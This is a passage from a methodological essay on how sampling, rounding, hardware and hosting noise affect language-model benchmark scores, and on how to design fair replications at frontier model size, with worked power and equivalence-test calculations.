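The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Interventional skill divides each model's gain by its own error without the treatment information, and that error was smallest for Sonnet. When error is measured as a share of one common baseline error, the treatment description reduced it by 10.8 points for Sonnet, 5.8 for Haiku and 4.8 for Llama. Sonnet's gain is then a little less than twice Haiku's, compared with two and a half times in interventional skill.

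Koyun handles a similar comparison correctly elsewhere in the study. To check for memorised results, Koyun split the trials by whether Llama could have seen their results in training. Llama's skill was 0.01 [−0.10, 0.12] on trials it couldn't have seen and 0.10 [0.01, 0.19] on the rest. Only the second interval excludes zero, but Koyun calculated the difference, −0.09 [−0.24, 0.06], and judged the data inconclusive. Koyun has released every prediction, so anyone can also calculate the difference between two models by resampling the trials for both together.

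## What noise remains when the model is very large?

Claude Sonnet 5 was the strongest of Koyun's three models, yet it had the widest interval. The error from sampling questions depends on how many there are. A model of any size that answers 70% of 30 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 points. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, two such models have to differ by 16 points, about five questions, for the difference to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect is 23 points.

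### Thirty questions

Many claims about mathematical reasoning rest on tests of this length. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. They used the 30 questions of AIME 2024, 40 questions from another American competition, and 500 questions from MATH. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs.

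The upper figure, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. If a model answers n questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is largest when each answer has a 50% chance of being right, and even then it is only √(0.25/n), or 9.1 points for 30 questions. The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. That gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 4 points, a little more than one question.

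Noise of that size can still hide most of the gains researchers were reporting. Five of the nine models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the improvements from such methods on AIME fell within the original model's own range of scores. The methods may still have an effect, but a single run on 30 questions could not have shown it.

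They recommend averaging at least ten runs, but this reduces only the noise from sampling answers. If the choice of questions and the sampling of answers contribute equally to the variance, ten runs reduce the standard error from 8.4 points to 6.2, and more runs can't reduce it below 5.9.

Some developers were already averaging over more runs than that, and Hochlehnert and colleagues cite DeepSeek's use of 64. The best models have since come close to 100% on these tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, reports a score of 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts. That is about 15 wrong answers out of 960. The score is very stable, but no intervention could raise it by more than 1.6 percentage points.

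Small tests are now more of a problem when evaluating agents. Wang points out that leading agent tests often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. If models solve a fair share of the tasks, a test still needs the usual sample size, even when the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Some defend small tests of such tasks because each success is more informative when guessing is ruled out. Wang accepts this for something like a famous open problem, where one success would be enough. But a test made of such problems would almost always produce failures, so we would learn nothing from it.

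### What repeated answers buy

Wang measured question noise and answer noise separately by using about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, the same 500 questions that Hochlehnert and colleagues used. In paired comparisons between models, the standard error from answers was about twice the standard error from questions. The same questions are hard for models of similar ability, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the question noise but not the randomness in their answers.

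Let r be the standard error from questions divided by the standard error from single answers, both for the paired difference. Averaging K answers per question then multiplies the total standard error by

√((1/K + r²)/(1 + r²))

On MATH500, r is about 1/2. It was about 1/6 when Wang compared two coding agents, trained from the same checkpoint, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the minimum detectable effect for both values of r, assuming 500 questions and scores near 50%.

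| Answers per question | r = 1/2 (different models) | r = 1/6 (closely related models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 1.0 point |

Repeated answers therefore help most when the two conditions are nearly the same model, as when a researcher tests a prompt or a small intervention. In Wang's coding example, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5, close to the 3.6 that the formula predicts.

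Whether a stronger model has less noise depends on which noise is meant. The total variance for a single answer per question follows from accuracy, and Wang's formula for it has no separate term for model size. What changes with strength is how the total divides. Wang describes a model's success rates on individual questions with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. For a single model, this gives

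share of variance from answers = (a + b)/(a + b + 1)

If a + b = 1, half the noise comes from the model's answers and half from the choice of questions. Wang finds that a + b tends to fall as accuracy rises. A strong model solves most questions either nearly always or almost never, while a weak one has middling success rates on many of them. The answers therefore account for a smaller share of a stronger model's noise, so repeating the test removes less of it.

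Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, are an exception because their success rates on individual questions are less extreme than those of other models with the same accuracy. All the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested were distilled or derived from distilled ones, so their scores may vary more between runs than those of other models. Sampling temperature also matters. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, more of the noise came from the answers than from the questions at a temperature of 0.8, and the reverse was true at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

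Averaging enough answers can also make a trivial difference significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough answers, this difference becomes significant, but both models would score 100% if each gave the majority vote of many attempts.

### Answer noise that looks like training noise

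Sampled answers can make training runs look more different than they are. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined a claim that reinforcement learning can't teach models to solve certain hard mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, five times with different seeds on 1,023 problems. A problem counted as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. To compare two lists of hard problems, they used

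Jaccard index = problems on both lists / problems on either list

With 32 answers per problem, lists from different training seeds had an index of 0.751. Two lists from the same checkpoint, made from separately sampled answers, had an index of 0.798. Resampling answers from one model therefore reproduced 81% of the disagreement between seeds (0.202/0.249, where disagreement is 1 minus the index).

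Answer noise is the larger source of disagreement here, but training differences alone would still produce an estimated 60% of the observed disagreement if the researchers had unlimited answers. That is more than the other 19% because independent sources of noise add as variances, while the number of problems that cross a threshold grows roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the estimates.

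Getting stable labels takes more answers than researchers usually collect. Chakma and colleagues estimate that two lists would have an index of 0.63 with 8 answers per problem and 0.73 with 16, and that reaching 0.90 would take 242 answers per problem. Before measuring, they predicted an index of 0.813 for 40 answers and 0.840 for 64. They then measured 0.845 and 0.874, both within the intervals they had stated.

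Combining labels from several runs doesn't solve the problem. The original study's rule kept 74 problems when applied to all five runs, while single runs kept 145 to 150 and another way of combining the five kept 228. Pooling the answers before applying the threshold works better. With 128 answers per problem, one pooled decision gave an index of 0.877, compared with 0.791 when a problem had to count as hard in all four blocks of 32.

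These numbers come from a very small model and depend on how many problems have success rates near the threshold. A stronger model with more extreme success rates might have fewer such problems and therefore more stable labels. Resampling the same model before attributing differences to the training seed is necessary at any size.

### Three runs of each current model

In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested some of the largest models in use. Their test has 1,586 images in which a model must count objects while something suggests a wrong number, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". Each image comes with a neutral question, the same question with a hint about how to count, and a longer question that places the count in an everyday situation. They ran six models three times on each version of the question.

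The table shows the standard deviation between runs. The last column combines the three versions by averaging their variances.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral question | Standard deviation, neutral question | Standard deviation, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28.2% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 0.92 | 0.61 |
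| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1% | 1.26 | 1.09 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and question, the standard deviation is 0.70 points. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by 1.96 × √2 and treat 1.93 points as the smallest gap that can distinguish two single runs. However, this is the threshold for significance, and the minimum detectable effect is larger, at about 2.8 points. Their main results average three runs, which lowers the significance threshold to about 1.1 points.

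GPT-6 Astra was the least noisy model overall and Kimi K3 the noisiest, but three runs per question can't establish the ranking. Their variances differ by a factor of 6.8. That difference would have a p-value of about 0.03 if the pair had been chosen in advance, but they are the two extremes of six models, so this p-value overstates the evidence. Kimi K3's noise on the neutral question was 1.26 points, more than the 0.95 points expected at most from independent answers at its accuracy. Three runs would show at least 1.26 points by chance up to 17% of the time, so this isn't good evidence of an additional source of noise.

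The threshold also leaves out noise from the choice of images. For a model that scores 43% on 1,586 images, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. With one run each, two models would have to differ by about 2.4 points before we could expect the result to hold for other images of the same kind. This hardly matters for the paper's main effect, since the hint raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the gain from the hint rose from 8.8 points at 4 billion parameters to 13.4 at 27 billion, so in this case a larger model made the effect easier to find.

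The wording of the question affected accuracy far more than the sampling of answers did. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording can change which objects a person would count, so the increase doesn't measure noise alone.

### Why identical weights give different answers

A trained model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the likeliest token. The variation starts with rounding. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose the computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.

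A model performs many such sums for each token, and the order of the additions depends on how the computer divides up the work. A server handles several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. Batch size varies from moment to moment with the number of users. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation when a model runs on a single graphics processor.

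An older explanation for why answers vary between identical runs is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model processing text usually doesn't use the operations whose results depend on that order. If batch size is responsible instead, repeating the same batch on the same machine should give identical answers, whereas unpredictable timing could make them differ.

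Most rounding errors don't change which token the model chooses, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can swap them. The model then continues from a different text, so two answers to the same question may have little in common. Long answers contain more near-ties. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, a 200-token answer would change 2% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 63% of the time.

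*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on scores by running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

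| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, vary most. The largest figure, 9.15 points, is as high as it would be if a coin toss decided whether the model got each AIME question right. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removed none of the noise it was meant to remove. The same model varied by only about a point on the 500 questions of MATH500, which suggests that rounding differences mostly average out over questions, as differences between sampled answers do.

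Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding is also a reason to do more runs when a model samples its answers at random. Rounding seems less of a concern in this case, because if an error only replaces one random answer with another, the scores vary about as much as they would have anyway. Rounding adds to the noise only if it changes how often the model is right.

### What large models add

A model too large for one processor must run on several, and the number of processors can also change the order of additions. In *batch invariant kernels deterministic llm inference*, Chugh describes the most detailed example from a large model, an experiment in which the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992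 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The experiment shows that rounding still changes the generated text at 235 billion parameters. It doesn't show how much rounding changes a score, because it used a single prompt and two differently worded answers can both be right.

Mixture-of-experts models can also turn a small error into a large one through routing. At each layer, a router scores parts of the network called experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the layer's output then changes by far more than the original error. This may cause some of the variation in Qwen3-235B's answers. The experiment can't show how much, because that would require repeating the runs with the choice of experts held fixed.

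Whoever controls the server can remove the effect of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built these into SGLang, a program for running language models, and made reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B fully reproducible. The slowdown was about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits but do all the arithmetic in 32.

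Making answers reproducible doesn't make them more accurate. A server that always adds numbers in the same order gives the same answer every time, but another equally valid order might have given a different one. The score from a deterministic run is therefore still a single sample, and repeating the run doesn't show how much the score could have varied.

Changing the hardware can also shift scores when the model generates no text. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reports that evaluating the same weights on a different type of processor moved the loss by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. That is small compared with the 0.24 between the study's smallest and largest models (140 million and 1.3 billion parameters), but one of the differences studied at 1.3 billion parameters was 0.0048. The researchers therefore make their closest comparisons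 within one session on the same hardware, where both models' losses shift together.

The effect of hardware on accuracy may be larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models on five computing clusters and found gaps of up to 8 points on AIME for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. If each score was an average of ten runs, as is usual in their work, answer sampling alone would typically produce a gap of 3 or 4 points, so hardware can't explain the whole difference.

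### The same model from different hosts

Very few researchers can run the largest open-weight models on their own machines, so researchers often pay a company to host them. Hosts may use different software, store the weights with fewer bits (quantization) or format prompts differently. These choices can make the model consistently better or worse, and unlike rounding noise, the resulting error doesn't average out over more questions or answers.

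Moonshot AI has tested how tool calling varies between companies that host Kimi K2, a model that *Born To Be Agentic* puts at a trillion parameters. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures how closely each host's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own service, and how many of the host's calls have the required format. Moonshot, which isn't a neutral judge because it sells access to Kimi itself, reports "significant differences" between hosts and warns that they affect K2's results on other tests.

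However, a separate account, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, supports the point. It describes an attempt to match the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's service using vLLM, another program for running models. For good results, it advises using only copies of K2 whose chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation and a list of tools into the text the model reads, is newer than a certain update. Two researchers could therefore download K2 a few weeks apart, run identical weights, and get different results on a test of agents.

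Willison notes that knowing how a host stores a model's weights isn't enough to predict how well the model will work. He says open-weight models come with only loose instructions for running them on one platform, and he thinks tool calling is especially easy to get wrong. If someone tests a claim about agents on a hosted model and finds no effect, the cause may be a fault in the host.

Moonshot publishes reference scores with fixed settings so that users can check for such faults. The choice of questions adds no noise to this comparison, because both services run the same model on the same test and only their answers vary. On AIME 2025, Moonshot's own service made about 15 errors in 960 answers. An equally good host could make up to about 11 more by chance, which is 1.1 points, and a larger shortfall would suggest a fault. But these problems can be solved without tools, so a host that garbles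 every tool call could still match the reference score.

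## What would be a fair replication at frontier size?

A faulty host and a missing effect can produce the same null result, so anyone retesting a claim on a very large model has to design the test so that a null result would count against the claim. Repeating the test on a bigger model isn't enough. FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a preliminary handbook from a network of reproducibility researchers, cites a study in which repeating failed replications changed their outcomes only if the researchers had fixed obvious weaknesses.

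### The same effect, with room to show

The replication has to test the same treatment as the original. Zhao, Lu and colleagues retested HyperConnections, a modification that adds parallel channels between the layers of a Transformer. Its developers report a benefit in a model with 671 billion parameters. In the retest, it lowered the average score by 2.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. But the retest's software couldn't mix the channels on the way into a layer, so it covered only the output side of the design. These results are therefore weak evidence about the full design at any size. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also repeat older advice from Narang and colleagues to try a modification in more than one codebase, which would expose a programming error that affects both model sizes.

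The same scoring rule can measure different things in different models. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on answers from a stronger model, and it picked up the stronger model's wordy style. With a fixed limit on answer length, the share of answers cut off rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, so the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most ability. A larger model that writes longer answers would reach the same limit. A replicator should report how many answers were cut off or unreadable in each condition.

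The score also has to leave room for the effect. Suppose again that a treatment adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of solving a question. Its gain is then at least 80% of its maximum if the model solves between 28% and 72% of the questions. On a four-choice test, where guessing adds to the score, that means a score between 46% and 79%. The replicator can check the score in the control condition and switch to a harder or easier test if the score is outside this range, but picking out individual questions that the model got wrong would bring back the regression to the mean that affected Hakim's problems.

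### Several sizes within one family

A fair replication would test several sizes within one model family, and preferably within more than one, because families differ in more than size. The researchers should also name the models in advance. Otherwise, they could keep adding models until one shows the effect.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, followed this design with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used language models to simulate groups of 12 social-media users. Some users saw only a topic, and others also saw a feed of the group's posts ranked by likes. Before looking at the main results, they fixed the protocol and named four small models from different families and three larger ones from the same families.

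The feed made the users' final posts more alike, by 0.0082 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 in the small models and by 0.0109 in the larger ones. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, so the effect appeared at both sizes. The difference between the two increases is less than one standard error, so there is no evidence that the effect grew with size.

### A positive control and a measured null

A null result is informative only if the same test could have found the effect. FORRT suggests adding controls that check the method. It also allows researchers to order their success criteria so that they interpret the main result only if the check passes. The control should be about as hard to detect as the effect. Ferrara's control, a model that reported every change to its computation, was too easy to detect.

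The test also needs a case with no effect, because a measure can give a positive value when nothing has changed. Xu and colleagues showed this while studying whether a model can gain new abilities by training on its own answers. A common measure counts a problem as newly reachable if the model solved it in none of 128 attempts before training and in at least one of 128 attempts afterwards. They ran both sets of attempts on Qwen3-8B with no training in between, and the model appeared to gain 7 of the 25 AIME problems it hadn't solved the first time, or 28%.

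Chance can explain such gains. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128 attempts.

Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains, but it did not reduce the null to zero. Every training experiment had started with its own evaluation of the untrained model, which gave Xu and colleagues 11 evaluations to compare with one another. Across all 110 ordered pairs, the stricter measure averaged 5.8%. One self-training method had scored 4.8% on it, no better than no training at all. With only four evaluations, the estimated null could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get reliably within two points of the value from all 11.

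To solve this, they pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and ran an exact test on each problem. When they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn, the test found no false gains. As a positive control, they trained on answers from the stronger model. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, this training improved results on 8 to 11 per run, while self-training improved results on at most two.

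This control also had a larger effect than the main self-training method. It raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while self-training changed it by between −1.5 and +3.3 points. To cover smaller effects, Xu and colleagues calculated that, for a problem the untrained model had never solved, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a success rate of 2.4% after training. The test may therefore have missed smaller gains from self-training.

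An untrained control measures only the noise of the evaluation. Training adds more noise. On a separate test of 175 problems, three runs of the same self-training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A claim about a training method therefore needs repeated training runs as well as an untrained control. All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the evaluation noise would have to be measured again for any other model.

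### The smallest effect of interest

Researchers can show that an effect is smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero, and they have to choose the limit before they see the result. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example from physiology. Suppose a drug weakens a muscle, and acidification of about 0.3 pH units could explain the weakness. A researcher could then set the limit at 0.1 units, because a change reliably smaller than that would be too small to explain it.

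A prediction about model size can supply a limit in the same way. Someone who says an effect is faint because the models are small, and expects a clear result in larger ones, should state how large a clear result would be. If "clear" means that one training run per recipe would probably be enough to detect the effect, the threshold is the minimum detectable effect. With a seed standard deviation of 0.21 points, as in the baseline runs of Zhao, Lu and colleagues, that is 2.8 × √2 × 0.21, or about 0.8 points.

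Equivalence testing then checks whether the data exclude effects beyond the limit. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If D is the estimated effect, SE its standard error and B the limit, the researcher concludes that the effect is smaller than B in either direction when

(D + B)/SE > 1.645 and (D − B)/SE < −1.645

Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% interval around D lies entirely between −B and B. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at one end. With few runs, a larger value from the t-distribution replaces 1.645.

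*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) combines this with the ordinary significance test to give four possible outcomes. The examples below use a limit of 1 point.

| Estimate | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.6 | No | Any effect is smaller than 1 point |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | There is an effect, and it is larger than 1 point |
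| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | There is an effect, but it is smaller than 1 point |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 1.9 | No | Undecided |

Only the first and last rows are non-significant, and only the first supports a claim of absence. When theory offers no limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect as the limit. This makes the test feasible, but a small budget produces a wide limit, and excluding effects beyond it may not resolve the question.

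### Small telescopes

The limit can also be based on the original study's sensitivity. In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn proposed calculating the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then testing whether the true effect is smaller. If it is, the original study had less than a 33% chance of detecting it, so that study's positive result is weak evidence. The true effect may still be greater than zero.

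An effect that the original study had 33% power to detect is 1.52 of that study's standard errors (1.96 − 0.44). For the replication to have an 80% chance of excluding that effect when the true effect is zero, the effect must be 2.49 of the replication's standard errors (1.645 + 0.84). The replication therefore needs about (2.49/1.52)², or 2.7, times as much data as the original. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, gives the multiple as 2.5. FORRT recommends 4.5, which raises the power to 95%, because a false negative would lead to a wrong claim that the effect is absent.

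The multiple doesn't depend on the original study's reported effect. This is useful because studies are more likely to be published if they overestimate their effect. In an example from Simonsohn, the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, but published studies with 20 people per group report an average effect of 0.78. If original studies have 50% power, replications designed for 80% power based on the reported effects actually have about 51%.

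Usman and Williamson's second result shows how the rule works. In the small models, the feed reduced the share of users who stayed on their original side of a debate by 3.9 points. In the larger models the reduction was 1.0 point and not significant. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for the small-model estimate, so the 33% limit is about 2.0 points. The 90% interval for the larger models includes reductions of up to 2.5 points, which is above that limit, so the replication is undecided. The replication had 48 groups of matched trials. The original had 64, so the replication would have needed 160 to meet Simonsohn's multiple of 2.5.

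For language models, the multiple has to apply to whatever causes most of the noise. For a claim about a training recipe, that may mean multiplying the number of training runs rather than the number of questions.

If an effect is too small to detect in a trillion-parameter model, the original result from a small model may still be correct, since effects can disappear as models get larger. To find out whether the original result was a false alarm, the replicator has to repeat the test at the original size too.

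Other rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Simonsohn (2015), in *Accepting the Null*, compares his rule with a Bayesian test of whether the replication fits zero better than it fits the effect expected from the original. In one psychology experiment, the original found an effect of 2.14 standard deviations with 99 people, and the replication found 0.26 with 14. The Bayesian test strongly favours no effect, because the expected effect was so large. Simonsohn calls the replication inconclusive, because its interval extends to 1.14. His conclusion seems more useful here, since 14 people are too few to rule out a large effect, although he admits that the choice is partly a matter of taste.

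Directly comparing the two studies takes even more data. If each has 80% power to detect an effect, the test for a difference between them has only about 51% power, because the comparison includes the noise of both studies. To raise that to 80%, each study needs about 98% power on its own. Hedges and Schauer give the same figure as an example and conclude that a single replication usually can't settle whether a result replicates.

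### How many training runs?

When the claim concerns a training recipe, these requirements translate into a number of runs. With a seed standard deviation σ and a true effect Δ, the number per recipe for 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

With the standard deviation of 0.0021 that Zhao, Lu and colleagues measured (0.21 points), this gives:

| True effect | Runs per recipe if σ is known | Runs per recipe if σ comes from the same runs |
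|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 31 | 32 |
| 0.003 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.006 | 2 | 4 |

The last column uses the t-distribution, which matters most when there are few runs. For an effect of 0.006, two runs per recipe would give only about 36% power, and three would give about 75%.

Showing that an effect is absent takes slightly more data than detecting one. Lakens's formula replaces (1.96 + 0.84) with (1.645 + 1.28), so ruling out effects of 0.003 or more in either direction takes about nine runs per recipe if σ is known and the true effect is zero.

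The bigger uncertainty is in σ. Three runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 points are compatible with a true value between 0.11 and 1.3, so the number of runs required per recipe for an effect of 0.3 points could be from about 2 to 300. Pooling the three designs that have repeated runs, again assuming equal seed variance, gives an estimate of 5 runs, with a range of about 2 to 23. A replicator should therefore start with a few runs of several designs, then decide how many more to add.

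Both recipes need repeated runs, since the noisier one limits the precision of the comparison. When several treatments share one baseline, as they did at 3 billion parameters in the study of Transformer modifications, the baseline should get more runs than each treatment. For k treatments with n runs each, the most efficient number of baseline runs is n√k, or about eight for seven treatments with three runs each.

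### When a larger model saves compute

A larger model needs fewer runs if the effect grows relative to the noise, but each run takes more compute. Let s be the ratio of the two model sizes, and let g be the factor by which Δ/σ grows. The number of runs is then divided by g². Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the total is multiplied by

s/g² if the number of tokens is fixed, or s²/g² if tokens grow with parameters

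The larger model saves compute only if g exceeds √s in the first case, or s in the second.

In Zhao, Lu and colleagues' results, the average gain of the seven surviving modifications grew by a factor of 2.4 from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters (s = 2.5). If the seed noise stayed the same, which nobody checked, g is also 2.4. That is above the fixed-token threshold of √2.5, or about 1.6, and the larger model would need less than half the smaller one's total compute. With proportionally more tokens, the threshold is 2.5, so the larger model would need slightly more compute than the smaller one.

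Machine time can increase faster than this formula suggests. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report about 16 hours on eight accelerators for a run at 1.2 billion parameters and about three days on 16 accelerators at 3 billion. That is nine times as many accelerator-hours per run, so the larger model would no longer save anything unless g exceeded 3.

The thresholds become very high at frontier size. A model with 104 billion active parameters has about 87 times as many as the 1.2-billion model. If the noise stayed the same, an effect of 0.3 points would have to grow to 2.8 points with a fixed number of tokens, or to 26 points with tokens proportional to parameters. Once the effect is about four times the seed standard deviation, the first formula requires only one run per recipe, so a larger effect can't reduce the number of runs any further.

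Detecting a small effect with less compute is rarely a good reason to train a very large model. The better reason is to find out whether the effect exists at that size, which small runs can't establish, however many there are.

### When only one training run exists

A developer usually trains its largest model once, and outside researchers have to work with that one model. This is a problem only for claims about a pretraining recipe or about models of that size in general, not for claims about that particular model.

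If the treatment is a form of fine-tuning, the researcher can apply it and its control to the one pretrained model, using several seeds for each. The variation across seeds is the right noise measure for testing whether the treatment works on this model. A second pretraining run might respond differently, and in the BERT experiments of Zhong and colleagues, fine-tuning noise and pretraining noise moved in opposite directions as models grew.

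Fine-tuning with several seeds can also show which findings about a method are reliable. Xu and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning method with three seeds, and in every run the model began repeating itself endlessly, after one, two and three updates respectively. A single run would have been enough to suggest, correctly, that the method fails in this setting, but not to show how many updates it lasts.

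Late checkpoints help researchers choose tests, but they can't show whether the whole run was lucky. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) describes a pair of 123-million-parameter runs in which the new design led at all 30 checkpoints. Runs with other seeds later showed that this seed was unusually good for the new design and unusually bad for its competitor, so the consistent lead was specific to that pair of runs.

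Models from other families provide the most varied evidence. If each family's result were an independent coin toss, five families would all show a gain only 3% of the time. The families aren't fully independent, since developers train on overlapping data and copy each other's methods. Still, agreement among them suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one lucky run. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could come from size, data, post-training or the seed.

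A fair replication of a claim about a pretraining recipe at frontier size would include a second run of each recipe. When that isn't possible, the best option may be to repeat both recipes at several smaller sizes, use the results to predict the difference at the largest size, and check whether the difference between the single large pair falls within the predicted range. If noise doesn't grow with model size, one pair can still be convincing evidence of a large difference, but not of a half-point one.

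### Frontier size in November 2026

As of early November 2026, the largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. The parameter counts below come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*. Llama-3.1-405B is included for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
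|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | about 1 trillion | |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion |
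| Llama-3.1-405B | Meta | 405 billion | 405 billion |

A replication that claims to be at frontier size needs a date as well as a parameter count, because several of these models are only weeks old. Hermes (2026), in *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label*, dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported Mistral's release on 29 October, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* dates Meta's to 15 October.

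A fair replication also needs to specify which parameters count toward model size. By total parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven times as large as Llama-3.1-405B. By active parameters, Llama is still the largest in the table, with almost four times as many as Kimi, because it uses all its parameters for every token. The count can be ambiguous even within one model. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 8 billion active parameters when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text. It also lists a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, which is not included in the model's 552 billion parameters.

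Llama-3.1-405B is unrepresentative of current models for reasons beyond its size. It is a dense model from 2024, while all the current models in the table with a known active parameter count are mixtures of experts. Developers also train many of them for work that earlier models did poorly. Meta, for example, describes Muse Spark Open as a model for long-running tasks and complex software engineering, with a million-token context window. The null result for introspection in late layers of Llama-3.1-405B is therefore evidence about a large model of an older type, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a null result for the frontier of late 2026.

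### Open weights and closed models

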